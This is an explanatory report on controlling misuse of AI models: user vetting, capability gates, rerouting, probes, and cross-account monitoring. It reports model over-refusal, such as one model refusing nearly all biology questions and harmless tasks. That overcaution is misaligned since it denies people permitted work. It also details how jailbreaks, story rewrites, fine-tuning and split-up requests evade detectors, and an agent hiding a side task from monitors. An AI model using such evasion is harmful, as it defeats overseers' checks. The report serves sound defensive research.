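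The applicant's case depends on his record, which is the hardest evidence to interpret. Someone who tests security for a living will have asked the model many questions that look like preparation for an attack, while a patient criminal who knows that the laboratory reads past queries might have asked only harmless ones. Public credit for earlier discoveries would help the applicant, but it would not help a talented beginner. Wybitul recommends manual approval for legitimate researchers who cannot obtain the usual certificates. This gives them a way to get access, but a reviewer must then judge a person's character from a file. The reviewer is likely to be cautious, because approving someone who misuses the model could cause a scandal, while few people will hear about a wrongly rejected researcher.

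A laboratory that treats verification as a measure of safety will misjudge both the easiest and the hardest applicants to verify. The easiest, the professor, has asked for the most dangerous help, and the hardest may do the most good per hour of access.

### What the checks achieve in banking

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, with legal backing, and the results are poor by the most common measure. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder through the financial system in 2009. Authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through it. In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol, who studies money laundering policy, estimated that such policy had an effect of under 0.1% on criminal finances, and that banks and other businesses spent more than a hundred times as much on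 compliance as authorities recovered.

Both figures are rough, since nobody can count criminal money directly. They also reflect the whole system of controls, including police work and courts, not just identity checks. Seizure figures leave out deterrence, such as when a fraudster gives up on opening an account. But if the checks deterred most launderers, it would be hard to explain how so much criminal money still moves through banks.

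Banks' experience with money laundering is an imperfect guide for an AI laboratory. Launderers are often skilled professionals who have had decades to learn what banks look for. People who want to kill thousands with a pathogen are very rare, and few of them have practice at deceiving a compliance department, so the same checks might stop a larger share of them. But the laboratory also needs to stop a much larger share. A country can live with a system that misses most laundered money, whereas one wrongly admitted applicant might be enough to cause severe harm, as Shah and colleagues use the term.

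Banks also have legal backing that an AI company lacks. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and when customers began splitting large payments to avoid these reports, amendments to the law made the splitting a crime. Shah and colleagues cite this as a model for penalising people who try to evade monitoring. Without a comparable law, a laboratory that catches someone evading its checks can close the account and perhaps call the police, but the evasion may not be an offence.

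### What the checks achieve in DNA synthesis

The DNA industry is a closer match because its suppliers worry about the same catastrophe. A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how suppliers screen these orders. They compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order. Software flags near matches as well as exact ones, so staff have to review some orders by hand. Under American guidance, suppliers should also verify that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community", a test the independent researcher above might well fail.

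Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. The government issued its first guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money by requiring recipients to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers who followed the framework (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department). In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the future of screening after that order uncertain.

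The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, screen orders above a minimum length with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

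The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it has gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Under the policy, officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. NIST's duties depend on funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University. He welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers.

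Bipartisan bills pending in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 would extend the rules to every supplier. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed compulsory screening in an open letter in June, according to ChinaTalk. Large suppliers support it too, partly because they already pay for screening while some rivals do not. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers who refuse to comply would lose the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this pressure could spread American standards abroad without a treaty, which matters because about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China.

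Test results suggest how much the voluntary system missed. In 2024, MIT researchers including Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them genetic material from a dangerous virus that screening should have stopped. The testers were experts, so the result does not show how often an amateur would succeed, and it predates the new policy. But it does show that a company can follow its screening procedure in good faith and still ship what the procedure is meant to stop. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

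### Judging intent from text

A bank can see money moving between named accounts, and a DNA supplier can compare a sequence with a list. Neither can see intent, but each has something fixed to examine, and a rule such as the $10,000 threshold is crude but easy to apply. A laboratory has only the applicant's words. The question about viral surface proteins is the same whether a vaccine developer or a terrorist types it, and, as Wybitul points out, the user can make up any reassuring context. Verification replaces some of that context with facts about who the person is, which are harder to fake, but the laboratory must still infer the purpose.

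DNA screening is starting to face a problem similar to the AI laboratory's. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that federal standards would soon require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The guidance suppliers needed to apply this had not appeared. If specialists struggle to say which molecules are dangerous by function, an AI company should expect even more trouble judging which sentences are dangerous.

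The laboratory has an advantage over both industries because it can watch the work as it happens. Users have to return to the model with each new request, whereas a DNA supplier cannot see how its product is used after shipping it. A weak decision about whom to admit is therefore easier to correct, provided that someone is watching the account.

Outside testing is one practice that would transfer to AI laboratories with little change. NIST will try to get improper orders past suppliers and their screening software, whereas the government previously accepted suppliers' word that they complied. An AI laboratory could pay testers to apply with invented purposes and borrowed credentials, and count how many its reviewers admit. Shah and colleagues recommend red teaming for their defences in general, and this kind of test would measure the review process's error rate, which neither their paper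 nor Google's framework gives.

The other practice is to limit what gets published. Monrad and colleagues want suppliers' rules and disclosures to be vague enough that a bad actor cannot tell which supplier might let an order through. An AI laboratory must also decide how much of its use-case policy to publish. If it publishes the exact criteria, an honest applicant like the independent researcher can see what evidence he needs, but a dishonest one can write a statement to match. If it keeps them vague, the researcher may be refused without ever learning why. A reasonable compromise is to publish the qualifying purposes and required documents, but not the signs that make a reviewer suspicious.

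## How can vetted and unvetted users be served different capabilities?

A capability gate is a technical control that gives a dangerous capability to the users a laboratory has approved and withholds it from everyone else. Shah and colleagues write Model[with-X] for a model that has some dual-use capability X and Model[no-X] for one that lacks it. The simplest gates restrict too much. Opening the whole model to only a small group, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, also denies everyone else its harmless abilities, while removing X from every copy denies it to legitimate researchers.

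Shah and colleagues outline two designs that avoid these losses. In one, everyone uses the same model, and the system checks permission when someone asks for X. In the other, the public and vetted users get different models.

### One model with a permission check

In the single-model design, everyone uses Model[with-X]. A detector, often a small AI model trained to recognise risky text, examines each request. If it finds an attempt to use X, a permission layer checks whether the user has passed the review.

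Suppose X is advanced virology. A professor who has passed the review asks which changes to a virus would let it escape existing vaccines. The detector flags her question, the software finds her approval, and the model answers. When an unvetted user asks the same question, the detector flags it too, but the software finds no approval, so the system refuses or passes the question to a weaker model. If he then asks for help with a tax form, the detector doesn't flag the request and the full model answers. The laboratory can therefore give far more people access to Model[with-X] than if it had to vet every user first.

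Anthropic uses a variant of this design, selling the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is open to everyone and has detectors for dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted for vetted users. Anthropic can also lift safeguards by subject, and it planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

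Approved security specialists can get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, but only if they switch on an access setting for each sensitive request (OpenAI). OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to any request without the setting, including those from approved users.

### Two models

In the two-model design, the public gets Model[no-X], which the lab makes by filtering the training data or by removing capability X after training (unlearning). Vetted users get Model[with-X] through a separate, secured endpoint.

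An unvetted user's question about vaccines goes to a public model that knows little virology and answers badly. Nobody has to recognise the question as dangerous, and a jailbreak would gain the user little because the model has little knowledge to extract. A vetted professor gets the same bad answer from the public model. To get a useful one, she has to send her question to the secured endpoint and prove that she has approval.

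Giving unvetted users a model that lacks a certain capability only works if the laboratory can actually remove that capability. Shah and colleagues write that, ideally, restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Wybitul notes that unlearning often only hides knowledge. Filtering requires the laboratory to classify every piece of training data, which is expensive and will produce some errors. Gradient routing, a newer method, steers unwanted capabilities into one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part. In principle, a laboratory could make a model for each group from one training run by keeping the part for vetted users and deleting it for everyone else, but researchers do not yet know how much the method reduces general ability.

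The designs differ in what they cost and how they fail:

| | One model with a permission check | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Running a detector on every request | Preparing, testing and running a second model |
| Harm to legitimate work | Interrupts anyone whose harmless request looks risky | Takes the whole subject away from every unvetted user |
| Main failure | The detector misses a request, and a stranger gets the full capability | The public model still has some of X, or someone misuses a vetted account |

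The two-model design fails less severely, since a partly removed capability still gives poor answers, while an undetected request gives an unvetted user the model's full capability. But it also restricts legitimate users more, because a medical student who has never applied for access would lose ordinary virology along with the dangerous parts. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* makes a similar point about restrictions on violent content, which also stop a model from analysing novels that mention violence. GovAI prefers more targeted measures where they are enough, but accepts that even fairly blunt restrictions may be justified when the possible harm is severe.

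### Can a jailbreak get past the permission check?

Shah and colleagues say that the permission check is an extra layer that "simple jailbreaking cannot bypass". They are right in the sense that a jailbreak works by getting the model to answer, whereas the check is ordinary software that reads an account record, which no prompt can change.

However, the permission check runs only if the detector flags the request. If an attacker disguises a question well enough, the detector misses it and the model answers as it would a harmless request. The detector is usually an AI model too, so jailbreaks may work on it. The design still makes the attacker's task harder, because the disguise must get past both the detector and the model's refusal training, and the model must still understand the question.

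The extra obstacle is useful because refusal training still fails fairly often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals.

The best evidence on detectors comes from tests of Fable 5. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many harmful requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks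 completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. These tests support the claim about simple jailbreaking, but they are weaker evidence about what a patient specialist could do.

Detectors may also do worse when the danger is hard to see in the text. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a classifier meant to recognise hazardous genetic material by its function. It caught 72% of harmless stand-ins for toxins and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the other sequences. The test was small, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 89%. If a permission check relied on a detector like this, more than a quarter of requests involving toxins might never trigger it. Ali and colleagues also built a rule-based screen that hidden instructions could not fool, because it ignores free text and reads only the structured fields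 of a gene-editing plan. A chatbot cannot use the same defence because it receives only free text.

### A separate model for biology

Shah and colleagues cite a version of the two-model design that assumes jailbreaks will keep working. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, described it in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

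Greenblatt proposes removing data on virology and synthetic biology from the main model's training and testing that the model is weak at biology. The laboratory would then train a copy further on the removed data and offer it through a separate endpoint. Its users would have to submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would cover the cost of monitoring and discourage unnecessary use. Several different AI models would check requests and answers for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The laboratory would permanently ban anyone caught doing either and report bioterrorism to the FBI. The endpoint could also reject questions that do not look like biology, to stop users extracting biological knowledge in a form the monitors fail to recognise.

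Greenblatt assumes that an amateur would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, and that catching one request is enough to stop him. In his example, human reviewers can read 0.1% of requests, the automated checks flag a skilled attacker's dangerous request only 5% of the time, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance that all 100 requests slip through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The laboratory therefore catches him 99.4% of the time, even though the same checks would block few of his individual requests.

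The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. With the same 5% chance of detection per answer, the laboratory would catch someone who needed 30 answers about 79% of the time, and someone who needed ten only about 40% of the time. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with a weapon but concedes that this might be a key point of disagreement. The calculation also treats each request as independent, but an attacker who finds a working disguise will use it again. Greenblatt hopes that no disguise will reliably fool all the monitoring models, and that attackers will have little chance to practise before a ban. If 200 people tried, at least one would probably succeed, so he would close the endpoint or greatly strengthen the checks if more than three FBI investigations were open at once.

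He does not think the same split would work for cybercrime, because the main model will probably be capable of it. Much of what customers pay for is writing and repairing software, which draws on many of the same skills. But he thinks protection against cybercrime can be less reliable. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so most of the damage from a model comes from making their labour cheaper. He suggests that as many as 100,000 criminal requests might get through while damage stays below $100 million.

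OpenAI's products in 2026 fit this reasoning. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide to its programme for vetted security users, lists a general model, GPT-6 Sol, with an access setting, and specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber is a separate Model[with-X], but the public does not get a true Model[no-X], because the general models also have strong cyber skills and OpenAI relies on refusals and detectors to limit their use.

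### What happens to a flagged request

When a detector flags an unvetted user's request, ending the conversation is the simplest response but the hardest on users flagged by mistake. Shah and colleagues think that prompting the model to refuse may do less harm in those cases. They also suggest passing the request to a weaker model.

Honest users get an answer from the weaker model, and the developer can study how malicious users behave. Shah and colleagues say the second benefit holds only if the weaker model cannot cause large-scale harm and malicious users do not react to the switch.

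Both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted rerouting in 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for its later models:

| Model | Flagged subject | What the user gets | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Cybersecurity | An answer from GPT-5.2 | "A very small portion of traffic" |
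| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities | An answer from Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 5% of sessions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Offensive cybersecurity | An answer from Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Dual-use biology, some AI development | An answer from Claude Opus 5 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | A block | None |

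Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose the switch to another model. Anthropic tells users when another model has answered, and OpenAI shows the model's name in its logs and in a notice. Malicious users can react to this information, so the companies lose some chance to watch them unnoticed, but honest customers learn why the quality of their answers has dropped.

The other condition is also doubtful. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic applies strong safeguards to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training who want to make known biological weapons. The fallback model therefore needs its own protections, and Anthropic says Opus 4.8 may also block a rerouted request.

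Visible rerouting also lets attackers experiment. Greenblatt suggested rerouting perhaps the most suspicious 2% of requests and having people read the top 0.2%, but warned that this would allow some trial and error. Anthropic now makes it more expensive to probe some safeguards by charging for requests about biology, AI development or extracting the model's reasoning even when it stops them before any answer appears. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It limits the charge to these subjects because its false-positive rates are lowest for them.

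The published rates give little information about the people most affected. Fable 5's figure of under 5% is an average over all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with biology or hacking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes much higher refusal rates in outside tests. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, in some cases switching to Opus 4.8 partway through.

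Anthropic admits that it made the safeguards overly broad so it could release the model quickly. Users can trigger the newer models' detectors with text they did not write, because the checks also cover files, web pages and stored memories. For a working biologist without approval, Fable 5 was in practice close to a Model[no-X].

Customers who connect their own software get less help. Anthropic reroutes their requests only if they have set this up; otherwise the request stops. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access for these customers, rather than answers from a weaker model.

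### Fine-tuning

Customers who can fine-tune a model could get around both designs. Under the single-model design, a customer could train away the refusals, leaving only the detector. Under the two-model design, a customer could teach Model[no-X] the missing subject, which would be easier if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

Checking the customer's training data is harder than checking a request, because there are more ways to attack. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless-looking data can remove a model's safeguards. They suggest that the laboratory could mix examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data, as well as rejecting suspicious data. They also describe early results as promising for Safe LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to changes that should preserve the model's safety training.

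Greenblatt worries that a customer might use fine-tuning to teach a model something the monitoring models do not know, leaving them unable to recognise a dangerous answer. He suggests offering fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. This would be easy to enforce but would exclude university groups and small companies, even those the laboratory had carefully vetted.

### Releasing in stages

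Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment partly to help decide how to restrict access. The developer first releases a weaker version, which may simply have fewer tools, and can adjust the protections before releasing the full system.

OpenAI followed this pattern fairly closely in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users but held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since then, which is the kind of learning Shah and colleagues hope for.

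Anthropic limited who could use its model instead of what the model could do. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, and in June it judged its detectors strong enough to release Fable 5 to everyone. Trusted defenders can show a company how capable its model is, but they are unlikely to show how criminals would attack the safeguards or how often the detectors would interrupt ordinary customers. Anthropic was still trying to reduce Fable 5's false positives after the general release. A developer should learn more about both problems from a limited release to ordinary users, like OpenAI's, though this also exposes the model to more people who might misuse it.

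### How finely can a subject be divided?

A gate that covers all of biology burdens far more people than one that covers a few dangerous techniques. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, propose dividing the subject into three sets:

| Set | Example | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | How to obtain live dangerous pathogens or evade DNA screening | Almost nobody |
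| Dual-use biomedical research | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | Basic biology and widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The proposal combines both designs. Developers would leave the catastrophic material out of the training data and also have models refuse to discuss it, and they would reserve the dual-use material for models with controlled access. Wybitul's scheme would give people with the right certificate access even to high-risk knowledge, whereas Marshall and colleagues would withhold the catastrophic material from everyone, including ordinary scientists, except specially vetted biosecurity experts who need to test what a model still knows.

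To make the boundaries usable, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions, each approved by consensus over three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. For ordinary users, they wanted models to refuse the 398 questions in the top two sets and answer the other 144.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were concentrated in risky subjects such as virology and biosafety, so its safeguards were too strict on harmless questions close to harmful ones, but not across biology as a whole.

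The four models that refused most reliably also had a gap. Between 42% and 45% of their wrong answers came from one theme in the catastrophic set that Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. A gap like this is a worse problem for a permission check than a clever jailbreak is, because if the detector has not been set up to treat a topic as dangerous, an attacker can get answers just by asking.

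Google's results suggest that stricter safeguards do not have to affect harmless users much. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a developer cannot assume that a model will keep refusing as often as it did when last tested.

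Marshall and colleagues tested each model only as an ordinary user without special permission, so their results do not show whether a system can reliably open the middle set to verified scientists. Each question was a single request without a jailbreak, and graders checked whether the answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct. Marshall and colleagues also describe the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge as a gradient, so other experts might place some of the 542 questions differently.

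The value of one company's vetting also depends on what other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should have refused, and the other 51 models added only nine more. An unvetted user refused by one company could therefore get some kind of answer to almost all of them elsewhere. Answers from a weaker model may be wrong or incomplete, so vetting matters most for capabilities that only the strongest models have.

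## How can misuse be detected across a whole account?

A detector cannot always recognise a risky request from its text, but the rest of the account can supply some of the missing evidence.

### The evidence available

Shah and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that a detector could use. Writing fake reviews for a shop is a mild form of misuse that shows what each kind adds:

| Evidence | What it might show |
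|---|---|
| The prompt | A request for a cheerful review of a hairdryer |
| The model's draft answer | An ordinary review |
| The current conversation | A second request, for a shorter version with a spelling mistake |
| The user's past conversations | 300 reviews in two weeks for the same shop, each in a different customer's voice |
| Other users' conversations | Twenty more accounts asking for reviews of the same hairdryer |
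| Background on the user | An email address that belongs to the shop |

The prompt, the answer and the conversation are weak evidence of misuse, since marketing students write practice reviews too. The past conversations are stronger evidence, because few students write 300 reviews for one shop. The other accounts suggest that somebody is coordinating the work, and the email address suggests who. Each clue alone could have an innocent explanation. For example, the shop's owner might need sample text for a new website, and the twenty accounts might belong to one class. Together, the clues make fake reviews the most likely explanation.

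When a user disguises a question, the draft answer is more useful than the question for detecting misuse, because the answer must still contain what the user wants. The developer can check the answer before the user sees it.

A developer may use only some of the six kinds of evidence, because evidence about the whole account takes more resources to collect and some detectors can't process all six.

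### Four kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Developers can also train a separate language model to estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful, or give a general-purpose language model written instructions to look for misuse. Finally, people can read the conversations.

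| Detector | Evidence it can read | Cost and speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Any part of the current conversation | Very cheap and fast, because the model computes the activations anyway; easy to retrain | Unreliable on text unlike its training examples |
| Trained classifier model | One exchange or a longer history | Somewhat dearer and slower than a probe | Slower to build and to adjust when misuse changes |
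| Prompted language model | All six kinds | Cost and delay grow with the amount of text | Smaller, cheaper models are less accurate, and jailbreaks may work on it |
| Human reviewer | All six kinds | By far the slowest | Exposes private conversations to strangers |

Shah and colleagues recommend combining detectors because different detectors tend to fail on different requests. One common combination is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute scores every request. The system lets low-scoring requests through, treats very high-scoring ones as misuse, and sends only the doubtful ones to a detector that uses more compute. Human reviewers can then read the few cases that remain unclear.

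A probe is a natural choice for the detector that uses little compute, but it works only on the text that the model is processing at that moment. To judge last month's conversations, a developer needs one of the other detectors or a record of the probe's earlier scores.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes and cascades on requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this subject partly because harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models that had instructions to do the same job. These are the error rates of the probe they selected and of two prompted models:

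| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless text wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
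| Conversations that gradually turn into attacks | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Requests with publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The probe's overall score was about as good as the prompted models' scores, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That suits a product that cannot keep interrupting its customers, but it also means a detector can score well while missing many attacks.

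The probe was weak on the pattern that matters most for judging accounts, conversations that begin innocently and turn into attacks over several messages. It missed about a quarter of these attacks and wrongly flagged about one in nine of the harmless conversations that the researchers had written to resemble them. Flash missed fewer attacks but flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless conversations.

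One existing type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens, because one harmful request has little effect on an average over so much harmless text. Training on long prompts largely fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage stands out wherever it appears.

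Relying on the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because the probe has more chances to give something harmless a high score. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. An account's history is also a very long text in which only a few messages may matter, so a detector run on whole histories will probably face the same trade-off.

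The cascade worked better than either detector alone. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case.

Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini, drawing on these findings. But Kramár and colleagues studied only what a user types within one conversation, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They present the probes as a supplement to measures that act on users, such as those Shah and colleagues proposed.

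### Requests that are harmful only together

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 detector set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, many of them of such attacks. In the transcripts, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) works through the user's requests. The attackers typically split their goal into seven steps. In a harder version, the researchers placed harmless requests between the harmful steps.

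Most earlier tests measured only whether a detector ever flagged a harmful conversation, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did. In one of their examples, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent. They therefore counted a detection as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack.

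The detectors that judged the agent's actions did well by the usual measure, giving a random decomposition attack a higher suspicion score than a random harmless transcript about 95% of the time. But every detector did poorly at flagging the attacks at the right time, even though the period that counted as on time was typically ten messages long.

The results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. A language model played the agent and simulated the tools' output, and Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can always be more inventive than those in a benchmark. They also measured how many attacks a detector caught while wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be far too many false alarms for a popular chatbot.

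Simply showing a detector more history may not help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent hid a side task by spreading it over many changes to a program. The detectors that only saw more of the history missed it, and the one that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a detector that keeps track of suspicion across many accounts. It works in three steps:

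1. An ordinary language-model detector scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the request with similar ones from every account.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected several moderately suspicious entries, another language model reads the worst entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

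Few requests reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The system compares each new request only with a summary of each group of past conversations, because regrouping all of them every time would be far too slow.

Brown and colleagues tested the detector on cyberattacks they had split across several accounts and hidden in harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the detector refused any of its harmful requests.

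| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

Comparing accounts also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Both detectors became less effective as the share of harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of comparing accounts narrows when harmless traffic becomes very large. A real chatbot would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the detectors would probably catch a smaller share of attacks in a consumer product.

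Six testers then attacked the detector for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They could delay detection by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, which split one attack across several groups. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the groups' records for too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems.

The detector also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the testers had not expected. It could do so because attackers tried variants of the same trick from one session to the next. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation its flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. This is good evidence that a developer can detect more misuse by looking beyond the current conversation.

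### Signals borrowed from banks

A developer can also learn something from how people use an account, without reading what they write. Banks watch for unusual activity after they admit a customer, and Shah and colleagues suggest three of their signals for users who have access to dangerous capabilities:

| Signal | What it might reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from an internet address in a sanctioned or high-risk country | Someone whom the developer would not have approved | The user is travelling |
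| A sudden rise in volume, or more use than the developer expected | Someone using the account to automate an attack | A deadline, or new software that sends requests automatically |
| A change of ownership | Control by someone the developer has not checked | An ordinary company takeover |

These signals are easier to interpret on vetted accounts than on ordinary ones. A hospital that applied for access to test its own computers has told the laboratory roughly what it plans to do, so the laboratory can notice when the volume of requests no longer fits that plan. If someone opened a free account to plan holidays and write emails, without telling the laboratory how they would use it, the laboratory can only compare this month's use with last month's.

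Changes of ownership are also harder to track on a consumer chatbot account than at a bank, which has legal documents naming the account holder. A chatbot company may know little more than an email address, so it would have to infer a new owner from indirect signs, such as new devices, different payment details or a sudden switch of language. Families who share a login would produce the same signs.

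Location is the easiest of the three signals to fake. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, and Shah and colleagues say a developer may have to ban VPNs before it can trust this signal. A ban might be reasonable for a few hundred vetted organisations, but on a consumer product it would affect many people who use VPNs for work or privacy.

All three signals depend on unusual behaviour, so they may miss a misuser who needs only a modest number of answers, lives in an ordinary country and uses their own account. They are better at showing that someone has stolen or sold an approved account.

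### Why most flags would be wrong

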